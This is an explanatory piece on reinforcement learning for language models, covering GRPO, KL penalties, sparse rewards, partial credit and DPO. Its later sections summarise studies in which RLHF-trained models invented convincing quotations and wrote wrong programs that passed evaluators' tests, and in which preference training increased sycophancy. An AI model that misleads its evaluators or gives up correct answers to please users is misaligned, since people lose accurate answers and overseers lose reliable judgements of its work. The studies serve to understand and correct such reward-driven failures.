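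The fifth step includes a safeguard called clipping. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, so the policy had already changed 15 times before it trained on the last batch. The software divides each token's current probability by the one recorded when the answer was generated. Once this ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no more gain. Many developers also subtract a KL penalty.

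GRPO mainly reinforces rare successes on hard problems and mainly suppresses rare failures on easy ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantages as √((1 − p)/p) for correct answers and −√(p/(1 − p)) for wrong ones, where p is the probability of a correct answer. With one correct answer in eight, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, and with seven correct they are +0.38 and −2.65.

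*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that the whole update for a problem is a contrast between the average correct answer and the average wrong one, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so its factor is p(1 − p). The division gives hard problems more influence. With it, a problem with p = 0.01 has 20% of the weight of one with p = 0.5, compared with 4% without it.

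Because the update contrasts correct answers with wrong ones, it raises the probability of the correct ones relative to the wrong ones, as *MulFeRL* (2026) proves for small steps. But Deng, Ren and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that the absolute likelihood of correct answers sometimes barely rose during GRPO training and sometimes fell. One possible reason is that right and wrong answers to a problem share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of the wrong ones can also lower that of the right ones.

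### Groups that agree teach nothing

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same is true if all eight are right. Only a mixed group changes the policy, apart from any effect of the KL penalty. With independent answers, the number of successes in a group follows a binomial distribution, as *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and the chance of a mixed group is

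1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |

As the model improves, the problems it has mastered stop producing groups with both correct and incorrect answers, and the hardest problems may never have produced any. A flat reward curve can therefore mean that the training problems no longer provide a signal, even if the model could still improve.

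A training run can also look like a failure while the model is still learning. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, with eight answers per problem, and in about 70% of steps the reward and the training loss were both exactly zero. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the mean reward was 0.48 in the steps with both right and wrong answers, and that the model was learning from those steps. Verma advises recording from the start what share of the answer groups are all wrong and what share are all right, since the first call for easier problems and the second for harder ones.

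Even a group with both correct and incorrect answers can produce an unreliable update. If only one of eight answers is correct, the update reinforces only that answer, with an advantage of +2.65. An odd turn of phrase in it is reinforced as strongly as the idea that solved the problem. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives the update's signal-to-noise ratio and shows that it rises with the number of successes in the group.

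### How far a KL penalty lets the success rate rise

With a KL penalty, the best policy is a compromise between a higher p and staying close to the base model, and for a 0/1 reward it has a simple form. The developer wants to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

where β sets the price of moving away. All correct answers earn the same reward, so changing their probabilities relative to one another adds divergence and gains nothing. The same holds among the wrong answers. The best policy therefore multiplies every correct answer's probability by one factor and every wrong answer's by another, and the only thing left to choose is the new success rate, q. The quantity to maximise becomes

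q − β[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Training to this optimum multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5. A problem with a success rate of p = 0.2 has odds of 0.25. Training raises those odds to 1.85, which is a success rate of 0.65. The same factor raises p = 0.01 only to 0.07. If p is 0, it stays at 0 for any β.

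For rewards that can take any value, the rule is to multiply each answer's probability under the base model by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Under this exponential reweighting, any answer that the base model could not give still has probability zero.

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which training may not reach. DeepSeek used β = 0.001 for R1-Zero, its first version of the reasoning model. Taken literally, the formula would then let the odds of success grow by a factor of e^1000, enough to make even a one-in-a-million success almost certain. But training can reinforce a correct answer only after the policy samples one, and at p = 0.000001 about one in 62,500 groups of 16 samples contains a correct answer. When β is small, sampling usually limits training more than the penalty does.

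### Mroueh's analysis of success amplification

GRPO optimises the advantage instead of the raw reward, which changes the factor. Mroueh assumes that each round of training reaches its exact optimum, with no clipping. If p_old is the success rate at the start of a round and p_ref is the base model's, the rate after the round satisfies

new odds = base odds × e^(1/(β√(p_old(1 − p_old))))

where the base odds are p_ref/(1 − p_ref). A small constant in the square root, omitted here, keeps the expression finite when p_old is 0 or 1. Since the square root is at most 0.5, GRPO multiplies the odds by at least e^(2/β), more than the raw reward would for the same β.

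The new success rate then goes into the formula for the next round. With p_ref = 0.2 and a strong penalty, β = 2, the first round raises p to 0.47. The second lowers it to 0.41, because the standard deviation is now larger and the factor therefore smaller. After that, p stays close to 0.41. The raw-reward formula gives 0.29 for the same β. With β = 0.5, GRPO reaches 0.97 after one round and nearly 1 after two.

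Mroueh proved that if this sequence settles, it settles at a success rate higher than the base model's, provided the base rate is strictly between 0 and 1. Near a resting point, the sequence settles if β is large enough for that point, but otherwise it can oscillate. There can be several resting points, and a success rate near 1 is almost always one of them.

Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K's training questions and drew 50 answers to each of its 1,319 test questions. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh also tracked the success rates on some individual questions. Some rose quickly to 1 and others oscillated, while the rates on questions with no initial successes hardly moved.

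These patterns fit the theory, but the gain was smaller than it predicts. The experiment used β = 0.1, for which the odds of a correct answer should grow by a factor of at least e^20, about 500 million. Any question with an initial success rate of even 1% should therefore have ended near 100%. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. Another likely reason is that the theory treats each problem separately, as if the model trained on it directly, whereas the model could improve on the test questions only through what it learned from others. Training also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the answers in a group similar, so fewer groups contain both correct and incorrect answers.

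The ICML 2026 version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* compares forms of GRPO that stay close to the original model with forms that mainly follow the most recent one, and examines when improvement stops. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) assumes that the success rate settles where Mroueh predicts and models how it gets there. It treats the success rate like a weight on a damped spring, with the optimiser's momentum acting as inertia, so the rate can overshoot before it settles.

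### Measured gains

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made this kind of training famous in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a base model with no fine-tuning on demonstrations. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or the program passed its tests, with an added component for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote raised the trained model's score to 86.7%, so selection still helped after training.

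The trained model's answers also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its work, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches, although it wasn't directly rewarded for doing so. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps, both accuracy and length jumped. Part of the higher success rate therefore comes from more computation per answer, which pass@1 doesn't measure.

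In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), GRPO with verified rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 from 4.17% to 10.83%. With four answers per problem, the number of correct answers rose from 10 to 26 out of 240. Training on grade-school problems from GSM8K therefore helped the model with competition problems that it had rarely solved.

Developers have used the same kind of reward in recent training runs. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) earned a reward for a program only if the program passed every test. Its training ran for 480 steps and used roughly a million answers. The 70-billion-parameter model trained for 180 steps.

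### What an outcome reward leaves out

GRPO computes one advantage per answer and applies it to every token. If a solution has nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, the update makes all ten less likely. If the model makes an error and then recovers, the update reinforces both the error and the recovery. *Back to Basics* (2026) points out that two correct answers in the same group have identical advantages, so an elegant proof and a lucky guess with the same final number count equally.

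Training still works because the errors tend to average out. A useful step appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so its probability rises over many groups, while training raises the probability of a harmless but irrelevant phrase about as much as it lowers it. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes this as a hope that the model will learn the intermediate steps through trial and reward. The averaging takes many samples, and more when answers are long. It can't remove a flawed habit that usually leads to the right final answer, because the reward depends only on whether that answer is correct.

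VinePPO estimates how much each step contributes to a solution's success. It has the policy finish the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compares the success rates (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*). If 60% of the completions succeed from before the step and 20% from after it, the step's advantage is −0.4, even if the original solution ended correctly. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments, this made each training iteration about five times slower but reduced the number of iterations needed. They used three completions from each point, so each estimated success rate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

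### When the model never succeeds

Verma's first serious attempt at reinforcement learning had a reward of 0.000 for 156 steps. Every answer in every group was wrong, so no update favoured any answer over another. Verma attributes this to a task that was too hard and a lack of easier problems to start from. The fix was to begin with an easier task, raise the difficulty gradually, and check before launching that some groups contained both right and wrong answers.

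Testing the model on typical training problems before the run takes little compute. If 300 attempts produce no success, the average success rate is probably below 1%, and the developer can change the plan before starting the run. Verma also recommends deciding in advance how many steps without reward should end the run.

Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether a better algorithm could overcome the lack of reward. Their task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The model saw a list of connections and had to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. With ten branches of ten nodes each, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never produced a correct path during training. They tried four methods:

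- Dr. GRPO, with only the final reward.
- VinePPO, which scores steps by the policy's own completions.
- Progress rewards, which score steps by the completions of a different policy, called the prover.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right and so encourages variety.

All four ended with a success rate of zero. On a small graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, all four learned the task. This suggests that the implementations worked and that the earlier runs failed because the model had no initial success.

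The failures had different causes. VinePPO compares success rates before and after a step, and when no completion ever succeeds, both are zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then gave the progress-reward method much stronger provers, which solved the hard task 65% and 85% of the time. About half or more of the steps now had a non-zero score, but the model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated words. They suspect the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained, since a step from which a strong prover can succeed may be useless to a weaker model. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning became unstable because it gives wrong answers very large negative weights when failure is almost certain.

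The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately left out demonstrations. Within those limits, it supports the formulas above, in which a success rate of zero stays at zero. The remedies that work add successes, or some other difference between answers, from outside the original problem.

### Easier problems

Ordinary Dr. GRPO learned to solve the ten-by-ten graphs when only the data was changed, so that half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes. The model earned rewards on these easier graphs and learned methods that also worked on the harder ones, such as following a branch to its end and then going back to try another. Once the model could solve some of the hard graphs, the rewards from those graphs could raise its success rate on them.

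Adding graphs that were too easy did not help the model solve the hard ones. When the easy graphs had two long branches, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, and when they had five very short branches, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the data and failed the hard half, so the average reward levelled off near 0.5. Prakash and Buvanesh found that mixing all the available difficulties worked, so a developer does not have to guess which one will help.

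The kind of problem a model practises on matters as well as its difficulty. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied programming puzzles in an invented language, based on a game in which factories sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The target puzzles asked for programs that accept tapes containing a given sequence of colours. After basic training, one copy of the model practised on puzzles about repeating colour patterns, and another on puzzles that treat colours as binary digits and compare numbers. The two sets were about equally hard. Only the first led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, probably because pattern matching is closer to what the target puzzles required.

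A developer can also choose problems to suit the model as it changes. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the √(p(1 − p)) limit on the size of the update and uses difficulty to select problems that still provide a signal. In most comparisons in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training with a curriculum also led to a higher pass@256 than training without one. This result bears on the later question of whether training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

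### Partial credit

Another remedy is to reward progress towards a solution. Suppose four of eight programs pass half their tests and the other four pass none. If only programs that pass every test are rewarded, every advantage is zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the better programs have an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

Sun and colleagues used such a reward to start training on the tape puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed all 12,800 attempts at the target puzzles, 128 at each of 100, which puts its average success rate below roughly 0.02%. GRPO with a reward for passing every test made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed produced quick early gains, but they levelled off after about 100 steps, and the share of programs passing every test stayed below 0.01%.

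Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for the share of tests its programs passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Each step covered 48 puzzles with 16 answers each, so even a success rate of 0.5% would give about four correct programs per step, enough to provide some training signal.

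Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment the model found the key strategy. But steady amplification would also produce a long plateau followed by a jump, so the curve alone can't distinguish the two explanations. If the odds of success double at regular intervals, the success rate takes about as long to go from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 50%, and only the second half of that rise is visible on a chart with a linear scale.

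Reusing earlier successful answers shortened the plateau before the jump but slowed the final convergence. Showing the model its failed tests also shortened the plateau but made training less stable. On a harder family of puzzles, even the first stage failed. The share of tests passed rose a little and then stopped rising, and the model never produced a complete solution.

Partial credit can also reinforce programs that are no closer to a solution. For example, a program that rejects every input passes every test that calls for a rejection. GRPO's standardisation can make this worse because it removes the scale of the reward. If one program in a group of eight passes one test in ten and the others pass none, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had passed every test. Sun and colleagues switched to the full-pass reward, which stops training from reinforcing programs that pass only some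 of the tests.

Verma saw a case where partial credit was misleading. A search agent rewarded for word overlap with the correct answer kept a steady reward of about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A separate reward for correct formatting can have a similar effect, since a model may learn to format its answers correctly without getting more of them right. Verma's fix is to multiply the formatting and correctness rewards instead of adding them, so that good formatting earns nothing on a wrong answer. But the formatting reward then no longer provides the early signal it was meant to give.

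### Demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from people or a stronger model can raise p before reinforcement learning begins. Even a small gain can be enough for reinforcement learning to raise p further. If demonstrations lift p from 0.0001 to 0.02, the chance that a group of eight answers includes both correct and incorrect ones rises from 0.08% to 15%. DeepSeek trained the full R1 model on thousands of examples before its first round of reinforcement learning, though mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

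A model trained on demonstrations it did not write may make mistakes that the demonstrations never cover. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the model on its own answers, using the probabilities a stronger teacher model would assign to each token. This gives a training signal at every token even when the final answer is wrong, so the model can learn before it has produced a correct answer.

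*Residual Advantage* (2026) compared three ways of training a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, averaging the success rate over MATH-500 and two years of AIME. Reinforcement learning alone reached 25.7%, distillation from a teacher alone reached 27.5%, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning reached 28.4%. Most of the gain over reinforcement learning alone therefore came from the teacher. The base model could already solve some of the problems, so the experiment shows that a teacher helps when rewards are sparse, but it does not test problems the model never solves. Developers working on problems that no available model or person can solve have no such teacher and have to rely on easier problems or partial credit.

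## What training on preferences does to correctness

Many requests, such as one for a short biography, have no answer key, so developers can't use one to compute a correctness reward. They can still ask people or a model which of two answers is better, and train on those preferences. The preferences may reflect tone, length or confidence as well as correctness, and the training method doesn't distinguish between them.

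### From comparisons to a score

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves these chances the same. The scores therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but no particular score separates right answers from wrong ones.

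*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually apply this model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a fine-tuned model. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to score answers. If the preferred answer scores r_w and the rejected answer scores r_l, the loss is −ln σ(r_w − r_l), which shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows. Finally, the developer trains the policy by reinforcement learning, with the learned score as the reward and a KL penalty.

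### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the previous section's reweighting formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which in symbols is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model before preference training, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

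r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

and Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−ln σ(β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

The two models can compute every probability in this expression, so DPO needs only a file of labelled pairs and no sampling during training.

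Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.10 and the rejected answer 0.40, and β = 0.5. Training starts from the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −ln σ(0), or 0.69. If training then moves both probabilities to 0.20, the ratios become 2 and 0.5. Their logarithms differ by ln 4 = 1.39, and multiplying by β gives 0.69. Since σ(0.69) is 2/3, the loss falls to −ln(2/3), or 0.41.

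Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's size is proportional to the probability of the wrong ordering implied by the model's scores, which fell from 1/2 to 1/3 in the example. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, for 0/1 rewards without clipping, GRPO's contrast between right and wrong answers has the same form and differs only in how it weights each pair. A more important difference in practice is that standard DPO uses stored answers instead of sampling them from the current policy.

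### The preferred answer can become less likely

Both answers in the example could instead have ended at a probability of 0.05. The ratios would be 0.5 and 0.125, which still differ by a factor of four, so the loss would again be 0.41. But the preferred answer would be half as likely as before training, and all the other possible answers together would hold 90% of the probability instead of 50%. The loss depends only on the relative size of the two ratios, so it does not constrain where the lost probability goes.

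Training on preferences can make the preferred answer less likely, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. According to their analysis, this happens because the model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so an update that lowers the probability of one also lowers that of the other. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers also lose probability on test prompts.

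A fall in one answer's probability need not reduce the success rate, p. A mathematics problem has a huge number of correct write-ups, and p stays the same if probability moves from one of them to another. The success rate can even rise while every preferred answer in the training file becomes less likely. It falls when probability moves from correct answers to wrong ones, which the loss does nothing to prevent.

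The usual fix adds a supervised fine-tuning term, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the preferred answer, so that the loss rises if that answer becomes less likely. Another is to remove pairs whose two answers are too similar, which worked better than the added term in the refusal experiment. Neither is always needed. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), plain DPO averaged 47.9% at best over seven mathematics tests, and a version with the NLL term averaged 45.3% at best. The learning rate had a much larger effect, with plain DPO's average ranging from 34.6% to 47.9% across the four rates tried.

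### Pairs built from known correctness

If problems have an answer key, a developer can form preference pairs without human raters by matching a solution that reaches the right answer with one that does not. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and made ten such pairs per problem. They trained the model on the pairs using DPO with a negative log-likelihood term, then had the trained model write solutions for the next round. Over four rounds, accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%.

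With the first round's data, plain DPO reached only 61.8%, and the preferred solutions became less likely during training. Training only to imitate the correct solutions reached 65.2%, but it also made the wrong solutions more likely, whereas DPO with the NLL term made them less likely. A vote over 32 answers from the model before this training scored 70.7%, nearly as high as the first round of training. After four rounds, voting raised the trained model's score to 88.7%.

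A biography contains many claims that can be true or false, but no single final answer to check. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs from biographies of the same person. GPT-3.5 split each biography into separate claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The biography with the higher share of supported claims became the preferred one. Ten biographies of one person give 45 possible pairs, so biographies of 296 people yielded thousands of pairs with no human labelling. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check each biography.

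The factuality-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had a 58% lower error rate than Llama-2-chat, which was trained with ordinary RLHF, on biographies of people not used in training, and a 40% lower one on medical questions. Tian and colleagues also tried a version without Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers, and used the share that agreed as a measure of truth. This method rewards claims the model is already confident in, so it can't correct the model's confident mistakes. Only the Wikipedia version both increased the number of true statements and reduced the number of false ones.

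Later work dealt with weaknesses in such pairs. The better of two biographies usually still contains some false sentences, and DPO makes those more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore trains only on the true sentences of the preferred text and the false sentences of the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts from ordinary preference pairs and adds true-or-false labels to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one. Such pairs arise because people often like detail. *FLAME* (2024) found that preference training for helpfulness encouraged long, detailed answers and made the model somewhat less factual, while training for factuality alone made it worse at following instructions. Training on both kinds of pairs improved factuality and instruction following.

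### Why answers from the current model teach more

Pang and colleagues checked whether later training rounds helped only because they added data. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, but running a second round with newly written solutions instead raised it to 78.0%.

One reason to sample new answers during training is that a model's mistakes change as it learns. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, misreads the question 50% of the time and makes an arithmetic slip 10% of the time. In a saved file of its answers, five out of six wrong ones are misreadings. Once training has fixed the misreading, the model might be right 80% of the time and make arithmetic slips the other 20%. Most of the wrong answers in the file are still misreadings, but every wrong answer sampled now is an arithmetic slip. New samples also reveal displacement.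 If training has moved probability from a rejected answer to a new kind of mistake, the stored pairs won't contain that mistake, but new samples will, and the next update can make it less likely.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by varying how often they updated the model that writes the answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with answer keys, and for DPO they paired correct answers with incorrect ones. The table gives the average accuracy over 50 answers per problem. NuminaMath is a large collection of mathematics problems.

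| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 |

Training on fresh answers raised MATH-500 scores by about five points, while the choice between DPO and GRPO made no clear difference. Answers from a model up to 100 updates old worked as well as answers from the current one, which lets developers generate many answers in parallel. Adding an NLL term, meant to keep preferred answers from losing probability, brought no benefit. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the preferred answers did not lose much probability in their runs.

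In a second comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with many methods in the same software. With 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, imitation of the supplied solutions 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. Online training's lead did not carry over to the harder MATH benchmark, where five methods scored within about half a point of each other. Li suspects that the choice of method matters mostly where answer format matters. Format did affect the scores. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the software accepted only one format and 62.9% when it accepted others.

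The order changed at 7 billion parameters, where offline DPO reached 83.9% on GSM8K and imitation reached 76.4%, barely above the starting model's 75.8%. Li did not run online reinforcement learning at that size, and so did not test whether its lead over DPO persists in larger models. None of the many published variants of the DPO loss was significantly better than the original in 100 runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Developers would probably gain more from improving the preference pairs than from changing the loss.

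### When the better-liked answer is the correct one

When people or a model judge choose the preferred answer, the pairs teach correctness only to the extent that correctness decides the choice. Suppose a model has a success rate of p = 0.2 and a judge compares two independent answers. Both are right 4% of the time, one is right 32% of the time, and both are wrong 64% of the time. If the judge picks the right answer in a fraction a of the mixed pairs, the share of preferred answers that are correct is

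0.04 + 0.32a

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a judge chooses between two of its independently sampled answers. The chosen answer is correct 36% of the time if the judge is perfect, and about 30% of the time if the judge picks the correct answer in 80% of the pairs that contain only one. If the judge does so in only half of those pairs, the rate stays at 20%, and it is lower still if wrong answers tend to persuade the judge.

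Even with the perfect judge, 64% of the preferred answers are wrong. Both answers in those pairs are wrong, so the judge has to choose by something else, such as clarity or length, and training then makes the preferred wrong answer more likely. A developer needs an answer key to drop these pairs, because the judge's choices alone don't show which ones they are. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped every problem whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch.

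Style can also outweigh correctness when the judge can recognise both. Suppose being correct adds 1 to an answer's Bradley–Terry score, and a fluent, confident presentation adds 2. A polished wrong answer then beats a plain right one 73% of the time. If the two answers are equally polished, the right one wins 73% of the time. Preferences are therefore a fair guide to correctness when the judge can tell right from wrong, at least one answer is right, and the two are similar in style. On hard problems, the first two conditions tend to fail together, because the model is usually wrong and its errors are hard to spot.

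### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested RLHF on two tasks whose answers are hard for people to judge. One task was to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write programs for difficult algorithmic problems. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task with PPO, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, allowing three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. The 35 reading evaluators and 10 programming evaluators all had relevant experience, and they earned more when their judgements were right.

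For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In the table, approval is the share of answers the evaluators considered correct.

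| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading: judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

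After training, the reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued consistently for one option, whereas the earlier version sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator thought of, while incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first test.

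When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used small models and fixed time limits, and it did not test how much extra time or expertise would have helped. In the programming task, a weak automatic check stood in for human approval, so that result is only indirect evidence about preference training.

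Preference training can also reduce accuracy on tasks it doesn't cover. In another experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same Llama model on ordinary chat requests, using an existing reward model to rank the answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares chat answers, rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised both scores, to 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on MATH-500, so both can improve if the training also includes a reward for correctness.

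### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the best-studied case of a model favouring approval over truth. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising the policy against this reward model increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the base model's highest-scoring ones. For example, suppose a model accepts a false claim 30% of the time, and accepting it always earns 0.5 more reward than disputing it. By the reweighting formula, training at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of acceptance by e, which raises the acceptance rate to 54%.

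Measurements on real models are less clear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

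Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models already lean towards an answer suggested in the prompt, especially if the suggestion comes from a professor rather than an unreliable stranger. But the base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models with further training gave it up more often, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

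The choice of preference pairs can explain such opposite results. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues found that OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller rise for an OLMo 3 model on a similar test. That test used a series of increasingly forceful objections, and the model already gave way about 60% of the time before DPO, which may have left less room for an increase.

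In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small one. The large model writes better answers, but it also gives way to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to make the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Training a model to imitate only the preferred answers from the full set raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, so much of the effect came from the contrast between the paired answers.

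Blank and colleagues found no pair in the data that explicitly showed a model giving in to a mistaken user, and only 4% of the examples had more than one turn of conversation. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. A developer who checked the pairs one by one would probably have approved them, because the preferred answer was usually better.

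## Training a model to give the answer that selection would have chosen

For a single problem, selecting among sampled answers and training on a reward can lead to the same result, because both make answers that pass a check more likely than they are under the base model. It therefore makes sense to ask how many samples selection would need to match a given amount of training, and a developer can train a model to give in one attempt the answer that selection would have picked from several.

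### One distribution, two ways to reach it

Suppose the check is perfect and best-of-N picks at random among the answers that pass. It submits a correct answer whenever at least one of the N is correct, so it changes the success rate from p to

1 − (1 − p)^N

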